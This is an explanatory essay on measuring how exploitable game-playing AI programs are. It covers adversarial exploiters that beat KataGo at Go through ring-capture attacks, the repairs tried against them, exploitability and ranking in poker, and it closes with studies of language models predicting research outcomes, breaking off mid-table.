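### How the exploiter learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both do.

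KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It normally combines this network with a tree search. Go researchers measure the size of the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a top-100 European player without search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

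"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes training a new network, the exploiter, against frozen versions of KataGo, starting from random play. The exploiter learned only from its own moves so that it would not copy KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would lose every game to the finished program, so training began with early, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever the exploiter won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one with more search.

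The first exploiter took advantage of the scoring rules. It claimed one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won, and the exploiter passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules KataGo had trained on, territory that still contained the exploiter's stones did not count for KataGo, so the exploiter won 99.9% of the time. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. But KataGo could resist the trick with just 32 visits of search, and a hand-written rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

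Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against a version of KataGo with that rule. The second exploiter won by capturing stones, and its method worked whether or not KataGo had the rule. These are its results against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
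| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two win rates have margins of error above ten percentage points, but the exploiter clearly won most of its games. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's exploiter wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo is exploitable by at least about 0.47 in probability of winning, close to the bound of 0.48 for OpenAI Five. But OpenAI Five lost to a stronger all-round player, while KataGo's exploiter plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. In the KGS games it still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. It may have lost some games for this reason, though Wang and colleagues doubt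 that it lost many.

KataGo, its exploiter and a human novice therefore form a cycle, in which KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the exploiter and the exploiter beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle because it suggests that the exploiter is using a specific weakness. The spinning-top pattern gave some reason to expect few cycles among very strong players. The exploiter doesn't directly contradict that, since it isn't a strong player, but it shows that a very strong program can still be part of a cycle.

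Exploitability alone would not distinguish KataGo from a program that resigns every game. Timbers and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that a strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs. Training the exploiter that captured KataGo's stones took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, far more than training the one that used the passing trick.

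### The cyclic-group error

The exploiter wins by getting KataGo to build a cyclic group, which is a group of stones that connects in a ring. KataGo misjudges whether the group is safe, and the exploiter captures all of it at once.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. The exploiter opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the exploiter began a small group that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo gradually formed a ring of stones around it. From move 74 the exploiter slowly enclosed the ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find. After that, the ring could not escape. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most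 of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The researchers tested whether the ring itself caused the error by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. In each pair, one position contained a complete ring and the other a broken one, but the correct assessment was practically the same for both. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two very differently. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group can survive, which fails on large rings. Rings are very rare in normal games, so training would have done little to replace this method with a better one.

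Looking further ahead corrects some of these mistakes. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten decisive positions from games against an earlier version of the exploiter. The final exploiter set traps that took longer to complete. The researchers chose five positions from games it had won against KataGo at a million visits. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

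Researchers can also look for a program's weak positions without training an opponent to reach them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, does this for a football-playing program by generating match situations and keeping those where the program falls furthest short of a reference strategy.

### Does the exploiter's access matter?

The exploiter had advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks. It could run KataGo's network on any position as often as it needed, though it could not see the weights, and KataGo never changed in response. These advantages do not undermine the figure of 0.47, because exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the whole strategy. But the result leaves open whether real opponents would find and use the weakness if the program's owner had not made it available for study.

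Wang and colleagues tested the exploiter, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. Its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it often predicted the replies wrongly. The exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and a player of novice strength could hardly have won 13 of these games through ordinary skill.

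The stronger evidence comes from a person. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the exploiter's games and learned to use the method himself, without any help from a computer:

1. Build a small group and let the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

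Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers and was then the strongest bot available there. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent virtually every time. He later beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several more programs, including FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is not public.

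So a person can exploit this weakness without special access to the program, but access helped researchers find it. Go players had practiced with KataGo and used it to analyze games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Keeping a program private may therefore delay an attack, but it offers less protection once someone has found the same weakness in a similar public program.

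Other weaknesses may be harder for people to exploit. Early in its training, the exploiter beat a weak version of KataGo, but the team's expert could not identify a consistent strategy in its wins.

### Repairs and new exploiters

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. The original exploiter soon stopped working, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the repaired networks. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

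Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would last. They expected Go to be a favourable case, because Go programs are far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the ring attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. They studied three defences:

- **More practice positions.** KataGo's developer had continued to add ring positions to its training, including ones that players had found online. Tseng and colleagues attacked the networks from December 2023 and May 2024.
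- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an exploiter, trained the exploiter to beat the new version, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- **A different network design.** KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer instead, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

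They trained new exploiters against each defended program. The table gives some of the results.

| Program | Exploiter's method | Program's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
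| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Practice positions made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR AI, reports that the exploiter in the first row won only 27% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. A different exploiter achieved the 56% against the May 2024 network, so the higher figure does not mean that KataGo had become more vulnerable since December.

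The gift attack exploits a separate error. Go's superko rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets the exploiter capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so one of the exploiter's dead groups comes back to life. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* notes that the exact form of the superko rule makes no difference in well over 99% of positions, and that the network's predictions do not change when the rule does. As with the ring, the situation is so rare that ordinary training games do almost nothing to teach the network to handle it correctly.

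In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the exploiter it had trained against, and it usually beat all the earlier exploiters too. The final version would have looked almost completely repaired if it had been tested only against those exploiters. Yet a new exploiter, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the final version, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. A high win rate against known exploiters can hide a weakness, just as a high win rate against other opponents can.

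The exploiter's 42% win rate in the table is below one half, so it gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. It is still evidence of a weakness, because the exploiter won by capturing rings that a human could easily have defended. Tseng and colleagues report that people could carry out several of the new attacks themselves.

The vision transformer was built to test whether convolutional networks cause the error. An earlier result hinted that they might not. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers says that convolutional networks with a wider view of the board did no better, but the team had trained them on old KataGo games, which makes the result hard to interpret. The vision transformer learned only from its own games and, by the researchers' estimate, reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It still lost to ring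 attacks. Even the original exploiter, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and consider self-play a likely remaining candidate. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing it would require an equally strong program trained another way, for example against a varied group of opponents like AlphaStar's league.

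They are more optimistic about training on a much larger collection of attacks. Learning to defend against any one exploiter took little computation, but finding new exploiters took 18 times as much as the defence, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

The 2025 conference version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* also concludes that none of the defences withstood exploiters trained against them. KataGo is still being developed, and in the 2026 release notes its developers invite volunteers to donate computing time for further training. But the May 2024 network appears to be the latest with published results against a newly trained exploiter, so it is unknown whether the current networks still misjudge rings.

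### Two Go programs ranked in opposite orders

Exploiters revealed a weakness in KataGo, the strongest program of its kind. Researchers may also want to use exploiters to choose between programs, which requires more from the test. Timbers and colleagues compared two Go programs based on AlphaZero that differed only in how they learned to estimate who was winning. One learned from the final result of each game, and the other from the estimate 25 steps later.

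The final-result program won only 23.25% of its games against the 25-step program, an Elo deficit of 207 points. The researchers then trained their ISMCTS-BR exploiter against each program, with the programs using 800 search simulations per move. The exploiter won roughly 20% of its games against the final-result program and 40% against the 25-step program. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the program that lost the match was less exploitable, and that a developer who looked only at the match might release the more vulnerable one.

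These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Both are below 50%, so neither establishes that a program is exploitable. They show only which program this exploiter did worse against after this amount of training.

Timbers and colleagues then changed the training schedule, starting the exploiter against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and raising the number in stages to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report that this brought the exploiter's results to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph of these results as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. On either reading, the exploiter went from losing most of its games to winning most of them, although AlphaZero had not changed.

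Timbers and colleagues do not say in their text whether the two programs kept the same order under the stronger test. The order might have changed if, for example, one program had several obvious weaknesses and the other had a single weakness that was more serious but harder to find. The second program would look safer when tested with a weak exploiter, but a strong one could reverse the order. A ranking by approximate exploitability can therefore depend on the strength of the exploiter, just as a ranking by win rate can depend on the pool.

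The repaired versions of KataGo show how much the choice of exploiter can matter. The exploiter that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Another exploiter, trained for longer, won 42% against the same program with sixteen times as much search. A developer who had tested only the first could have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits made the program safe.

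### A card-game champion

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, reports a similar contrast in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Players build decks and then battle with them, but Rubin studied only the battles and gave both sides identical decks. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its actions with a neural network, without search. Rubin's program adds search to a network that imitates an earlier competition program. The search samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards and picks the plan that does best on average across them.

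One version of Rubin's program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were nearly even in direct play. Rubin then trained an exploiter against each program for 250 rounds and averaged the last five evaluations.

| Defender | Win rate against ByteRL | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | About 50% | 90.1% |
| Search program, 16 worlds in the exploiter test | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search program, 64 worlds in the exploiter test | 56.6% | 69.3% |

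The exploiter's scores against the first two defenders differ by about 28 percentage points. It scores above 50% against all three defenders, so each score gives a positive lower bound on that defender's exploitability.

However, Rubin trained only one exploiter against each defender. Training can get stuck, and a second run might have found a better attack on the search program. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. The last two rows, for example, are not good evidence that sampling more worlds makes the program easier to exploit.

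The two columns also describe different set-ups, and Rubin warns against comparing results across them. The search program scored 50.5% when it used 64 worlds and did not know the opponent's deck. In the exploiter tests, it knew the deck, which Rubin found raised its win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%. The search program was therefore probably stronger than ByteRL in those tests, and some of the 28-point gap may come from its knowledge of the deck.

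Rubin also did not test the exploitability of the version that played under the competition's time limit, which he expects to be more exploitable. The result for ByteRL, which had won both tracks of the 2022 competition, is better supported. An earlier study used the same kind of attack, and an exploiter trained specifically against ByteRL won 90.4% of its games.

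## What low exploitability can hide

ByteRL was a champion that an exploiter could easily beat, but a program can also be hard to exploit and still finish behind much more exploitable ones. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven limit hold'em programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and the least exploitable one won neither of the competition's two rankings.

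One ranking ordered the programs by their average winnings against all the others. The other was a knockout that repeatedly removed the program with the worst average and recalculated the averages among the rest until one program remained. PULPO won the ranking by total winnings and Rockhopper won the knockout. All figures in the table are in milliblinds per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Average result against Rockhopper |
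|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper finished ahead of three less exploitable programs, although its lead over Hyperborean.TBR is within the margin of error. PULPO, whose developers had not aimed for an equilibrium, was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO takes the same action every time it reaches a given situation, which makes it easier to exploit but, according to Johanson and colleagues, helps it against weak opponents.

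These results are consistent with the exploitability figures. Hyperborean.IRO could lose at most 135 milliblinds per hand, and it lost 3. A limit that loose can't rank programs whose match results are within ten milliblinds of each other. The table gives exploitability some support, since the three least exploitable programs lost 7 or less to Rockhopper and the most exploitable one lost 77.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

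An equilibrium strategy earns little from many weak opponents because some mistakes lose nothing against it. Suppose an equilibrium strategy sometimes calls and sometimes folds in a certain situation. Against another equilibrium player, calling and folding must earn the same in that situation, or the strategy would do better by dropping the worse one. An opponent who calls far too often there therefore loses nothing to an equilibrium player. In rock-paper-scissors, no mistake loses anything on average to an equilibrium player.

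The test opponents in *StratFormer* make only mistakes of this kind. Caen, Winands and Soemers built all twelve by changing an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em only in situations where it already mixed its actions. The opponents are exploitable, but the equilibrium strategy should only break even against them. Its measured results ranged from −0.047 to +0.041 big blinds per hand, and these differences from zero look like luck.

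Other opponents also make mistakes that an equilibrium player profits from. In the earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues describe a Leduc program trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per hand from it. The program's NashConv was 4.78, so a best response would have averaged 2.39 chips per hand, more than three times as much.

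StratFormer departs from equilibrium to exploit habits it detects in its opponent's play. On average, it earned 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did against the same twelve opponents. It earned 0.821 more against the wildest raiser but 0.171 less against a player who calls slightly too often. Against the equilibrium strategy itself, it earned 0.050 less than equilibrium play would have. Its developers take this small loss as a sign that it remains nearly safe.

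A program that breaks even against an equilibrium opponent can still be very exploitable, because that opponent does not punish the overuse of actions that an equilibrium strategy also takes. The same doubt applies to a larger project, *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), which trains a poker program on a varied pool of weak opponents and reports that it exploits weak play without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. Finding out how much such a program could lose requires searching for a best response to it.

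### Exploiting an opponent within a budget

A player can also deliberately give up a controlled amount of safety. In one established method, the restricted Nash response, the player starts with a model of the opponent and solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely. With *p* = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model. Values in between give strategies that profit from the opponent's mistakes but keep some protection in case the model is wrong.

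Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a check before the program plays the new strategy. The user sets a budget, which is the most exploitability the program may accept. At intervals during a match, the program follows these steps:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. Leduc hold'em has 12 such groups.
2. Treat a frequency as a real departure from equilibrium only if its whole confidence interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
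3. Build a model of the opponent that assumes the smallest departure the interval allows.
4. Solve the restricted game for some value of *p*, then calculate an exact best response to the solution.
5. Play the solution if its exploitability is within the budget. Otherwise, try a lower *p*.

The check in step 4 does not use the model of the opponent. If the model is wrong, the program may earn less than it could have, but it still can't lose more than the budget per hand on average, even to an opponent who knows its strategy.

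Li and Huang tested this on 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em, over 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows the gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
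| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The third method earned slightly more than the budgeted one, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget. A full best response to a model can be extremely exploitable, and a player who uses it in half her hands keeps up to half of that exploitability. The restricted response instead hedges within each decision, which makes it much less exploitable.

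The simpler method in the second row did nearly as well as the budgeted one and stayed within the limit, though its users would have had no guarantee of that beforehand. In a comparison on six of the opponents, fixing *p* at 0.7 produced a strategy with an exploitability of 0.248.

Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents that tried to exploit its adjustments. One played an exact best response to each new strategy the program adopted. With the budget, the program's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips per hand, while without it the program lost an average of 1.79. Another opponent first played badly to lure the program away from equilibrium, then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

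Because it plays this safely, the program earned only 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy could have won. Small mistakes spread over the whole game are especially hard to confirm. Among 12 opponents that made such mistakes, the program acted against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. The method also requires an exact best response to every candidate strategy. Computing one takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em but more than a day in limit hold'em, so a program could not do it repeatedly during a limit hold'em match.

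### Exploitability and tournament rank

*Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) presents evidence against the idea that lower exploitability usually means better results. In one experiment, Kevin Waugh had every pair in a pool of Leduc hold'em strategies play each other, then ranked the strategies by total winnings and by knockout. Exploitability had a correlation of 0.15 with rank by total winnings and 0.30 with rank by knockout. Even at 0.30, differences in exploitability account for only about 9% of the variation in rank.

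Waugh's pool had 25 strategies, including an exact equilibrium. The equilibrium won the knockout because it could not lose to anyone, but it came only fourth in total winnings. The strategy in second place had an exploitability of 388 thousandths of a bet per hand. Another strategy, with about half that exploitability (200), came 24th in both rankings.

The way Waugh computed these two strategies explains much of the difference. He computed the second-place strategy with all its own cards distinguished, but against an opponent who saw only a simplified game. He computed the 24th-place strategy against an opponent who saw everything, but with its own jack, queen and king treated as the same card until the shared card appeared. This strategy limited its losses against a perfect opponent but played its own cards badly, and the rest of the pool profited from that.

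Davis and colleagues also mention cases from limit hold'em in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. In direct play, a strategy from CFR-BR, the method that minimizes exploitability in the real game, did worse than a more exploitable strategy that ordinary CFR had produced from the same simplified game. Another group varied the detail of the simplified game for only one of the two players and found that improving either exploitability or match results made the other worse.

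A likely reason is that CFR-BR trains a strategy against an unrestricted opponent, while ordinary CFR trains one against an opponent that also groups similar hands together. Most competition programs grouped their hands, so ordinary CFR's training opponent was more like them.

These results depend on which strategies were in the pool. Waugh's strategies were all fixed, and none searched for weaknesses in the others, so a serious flaw could go unexploited for the whole tournament. Exploitability would have mattered much more if he had entered an exploiter trained against each of them. The low correlations are good evidence that exploitability predicts little about play among opponents that don't search for flaws, but they don't show how the same strategies would do against opponents that do.

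### Equal exploitability, unequal difficulty

Even an opponent who searches for a strategy's flaws may not find them, and exploitability does not measure how hard they are to find. Davis and colleagues compare a strategy that loses the maximum whenever its opponent opens with a particular action with one that loses the same amount only if its opponent follows one exact counter-strategy throughout. An opponent who chooses at random between two options at each of ten decisions will find the first weakness half the time and the second once in 1,024 attempts, on average. The two strategies have the same exploitability, as do the strong chess program with one losing line and the program that always resigns.

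Timbers and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in Leduc hold'em. One strategy always folds, so it loses its one-chip ante every hand and has an exploitability of 1.00. The other, produced by stopping CFR+ after seven iterations, has an exploitability of 1.01. Their ISMCTS-BR exploiter took far longer to learn to beat the second. Almost any play wins the ante from someone who always folds, but beating the partly trained strategy requires learning which cards it misplays and when.

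Davis and colleagues argue that in a large game, an opponent probably couldn't compute a best response during play even if she knew the whole strategy. If the strategy is private, she would also have to learn it from the hands she sees.

But opponents don't always have to find a weakness themselves. An exploiter needed a lot of computation to discover KataGo's trouble with rings, but Kellin Pelrine could then use it without a computer's help. Training time measures only how hard an attack is to discover, and when opponents can share what they find, it matters more how hard the attack is to repeat.

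Training time also depends on the exploiter, so a comparison between programs requires the same exploiter and settings for each.

### A graded set of opponents

Davis and colleagues propose measuring the difficulty directly, with a set of opponents who look for weaknesses with varying skill. They describe each opponent by a response function *f*, a rule that takes the program's strategy σ₁ and returns the counter-strategy that this opponent would play. The program's score is its average payoff against that reply:

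$$v_f(\sigma_1) = u_1(\sigma_1, f(\sigma_1))$$

If *f* always returns a best response, this score is the program's worst-case result, which determines its exploitability. If *f* returns the same strategy whatever the program does, the score is the program's average result against one fixed opponent, and a win rate is an average of such results. Exploitability and win rate are therefore opposite ends of one scale, and the functions between them represent opponents with a limited ability to exploit the program.

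A single measure between exploitability and win rate isn't enough. Three programs could have equal exploitability but weaknesses that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to find. A strong opponent might win the maximum from the first two, while a weak one might win nothing from the last two. Ranking all three would then require both opponents' results.

Not every response function makes a sensible test, so Davis and colleagues define a class that they call pretty-good responses. A response function *f* belongs to it if

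$$u_2(\sigma_1, f(\sigma_1)) \ge u_2(\sigma_1, f(\sigma_1')) \quad \text{for all } \sigma_1 \text{ and } \sigma_1'$$

The responder's reply to the strategy she faces earns her at least as much against it as her reply to any other strategy would. She behaves as if she had a fixed set of counter-strategies and always chose the one that earned her the most. If the set contains every strategy, she plays a best response.

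In this example, a rock-paper-scissors responder can choose only "always paper" or "always scissors". The table shows what four programs earn against this responder and against a true best response.

| Program | Average payoff against this responder | Average payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | −1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −1 |
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 rock, 2/3 scissors | +1/3 | −2/3 |

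"Always paper" and "always scissors" are equally exploitable, but this responder can exploit only the first because she cannot play rock. The program in the last row takes advantage of this restriction and wins a third of a point per game whether she plays paper or scissors, while the uniform mix breaks even. However, the program would lose two-thirds of a point per game to someone who could play rock.

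In two-player zero-sum games, the condition also guarantees that the program does at least as well as its score if the responder misjudges it, because she then picks an item from her menu that earns her the same or less. With a response function outside this class, she might do better by mistake, and the program could fall below its score.

Developers can also train for such a score. Davis and colleagues' algorithm, CFR-*f*, runs ordinary CFR for the program, but on every iteration the opponent plays *f*'s reply to the program's current strategy. They prove that if *f* is a pretty-good response, CFR-*f* converges to the strategy with the highest score.

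Davis and colleagues trained programs in Leduc hold'em against opponents based on UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Before playing, each opponent sampled the program's strategy *k* times. With *k* = 0 the opponent plays at random, and as *k* grows it approaches a best response, so *k* sets its skill. UCT is not guaranteed to be a pretty-good response, so the convergence proof does not cover it. They trained programs at several values of *k* and compared them with a near-equilibrium strategy whose exploitability was 0.002 bets per hand.

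Each program earned more than the near-equilibrium strategy did against UCT opponents that used no more samples than its training opponents. The programs were highly exploitable, but they lost only a little to the near-equilibrium strategy and nothing to the weaker UCT opponents that were trying to exploit them. UCT opponents exploited a program when they used many more samples than its training opponents had.

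This is good evidence that some highly exploitable strategies are hard to exploit in practice. But the programs trained against the same kind of opponent that later tested them. A different search method, which the experiment did not include, might have beaten them with far fewer samples. The repaired versions of KataGo also did well against familiar exploiters and then lost to new ones. A graded set gives a curve instead of a single number, so a developer still has to decide how skilled the program's real opponents will be.

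### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe because whatever one player loses, the other gains. With a third player, an opponent can cause a loss without gaining anything. Li and Huang (2026) give a small example in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*. Player 1 can pass or make a transfer, which takes a chip from player 2 and gives it to player 3. At the same time, player 2 chooses to stay or withdraw. If he withdraws and player 1 makes a transfer, the chip comes from her instead. Player 3 makes no decisions.

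| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Payoff to player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass | Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer | Stay | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Transfer | Withdraw | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The payoffs in every row add up to zero. "Pass" and "stay" form an equilibrium with a NashConv of zero, because neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. But if player 1 switches to the transfer, player 2 loses a chip and player 1 loses nothing. If there were only two players, that chip would go to player 1, so she would have a reason to switch and the original choices would not be an equilibrium.

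NashConv is zero here even though player 2 could lose a chip, so researchers have to measure possible losses separately in games with three or more players.

The same problem affects programs that refine their strategy during play. Researchers know how to do this without raising exploitability in two-player zero-sum games, but Pluribus did it in six-player poker without that guarantee. Li and Huang tested refinement in small three-player games and measured the most any one player could gain by changing strategy. Without a safety check, refinement raised this figure beyond a small tolerance in 80% of updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc hold'em.

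One proposed safeguard is to calculate an upper limit on the increase in exploitability after each update and keep the old strategy if that limit is too high. In tests, this rejected every harmful update, but it also rejected harmless ones. In Kuhn poker, it accepted only 41% of the updates from a standard refinement method. Even if the check made no errors, it would not protect player 2 in the example, because it measures what players could gain and not what they could lose.

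### Players with shared interests

When players want the same outcome, an opponent who plays a best response does not do the most damage. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and score 1 each. Otherwise, they block each other and both score 0.

A program that always keeps left scores 1 with a partner who plays a best response, because the partner also wants to pass and will keep left. The worst partner keeps right and lowers the score to 0, but she also gets 0, so she has no reason to do it on purpose.

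| Both drivers' strategy | NashConv | Score for each driver | Score with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose a side by coin toss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

NashConv is zero in both rows, although one pair of drivers scores twice as much as the other. Ranking drivers by their score with the worst possible partner is no better, because it favours the driver who tosses a coin. The first driver's main risk is a cooperative partner who learned to drive where everyone keeps right. Each of them has a strategy from a perfect equilibrium, but together they score 0. To learn how a program will do with new partners, a developer has to choose some partners and test it with them, and the result is again an average over a pool.

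## Whether a best-response test carries over to research judgment

A researcher choosing between two ideas has neither an opponent nor a partner. She makes a prediction and learns from the work that follows whether she was right. Research judgment, also called research taste, is the skill of making such predictions well. *TastyBench*, a forum post about measuring this skill in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing which goal to pursue) from tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it).

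If judgment is a kind of prediction, a model should be able to learn it from feedback. To test this, Tong and colleagues trained their citation-predicting model on 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, rewarding it for each correct choice. The accuracy of a version with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, which is good evidence that it learned something lasting about what gets cited. It is less certain that citations measure taste, and *TastyBench* describes them as a probably flawed substitute.

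Tong and colleagues show each pair to the model twice, with the order swapped, and count an answer as right only if the model picks the correct paper both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%. One that guesses once and picks the same paper again after the swap scores 50%, and one that always picks whichever paper is shown first scores 0. The two studies of research outcomes described next use the same rule.

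### Predicting which idea performs better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results to test judgments about which of two research ideas is better. Each pair of ideas comes from a single conference paper that compared them on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and the idea that won on more benchmarks counts as the better one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that searches earlier papers for related results. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends.

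The fine-tuned system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1 with the same search program but no fine-tuning. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut, but there could still be one that only the stronger model learned.

They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models, and gave them 45 pairs from the test set. Five experts judged each pair, each spending an average of nine minutes on it. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic gives 27 (60%), but this overstates the experts' accuracy because those experts were chosen using the same 45 pairs.

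With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be from about one half to more than three-quarters. The system was also trained on thousands of pairs of the same kind, while each expert saw between six and twelve. The result is reasonable evidence that quick expert opinion is a weak predictor of benchmark results, but it is weaker evidence about experts who have time to study an idea or feedback to learn from.

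Published ideas might also be easier for a model to judge than new ones, so Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study. A language model had written about half of these ideas, and other researchers had carried them out. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each with a new idea and its baseline (the existing method it was supposed to improve on). The system was right on 21, or 63.6%. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not firm.

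### A smaller model on the same kind of question

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked whether much smaller models could learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on one benchmark, and fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. They also sorted the pairs by the gap between the two results, measured in standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores.

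The table compares their fine-tuned Qwen3 model with GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. The last row covers a separate test set of results from 2024 onwards in fields outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction.

| Test pairs | Number | Fine-tuned Qwen3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
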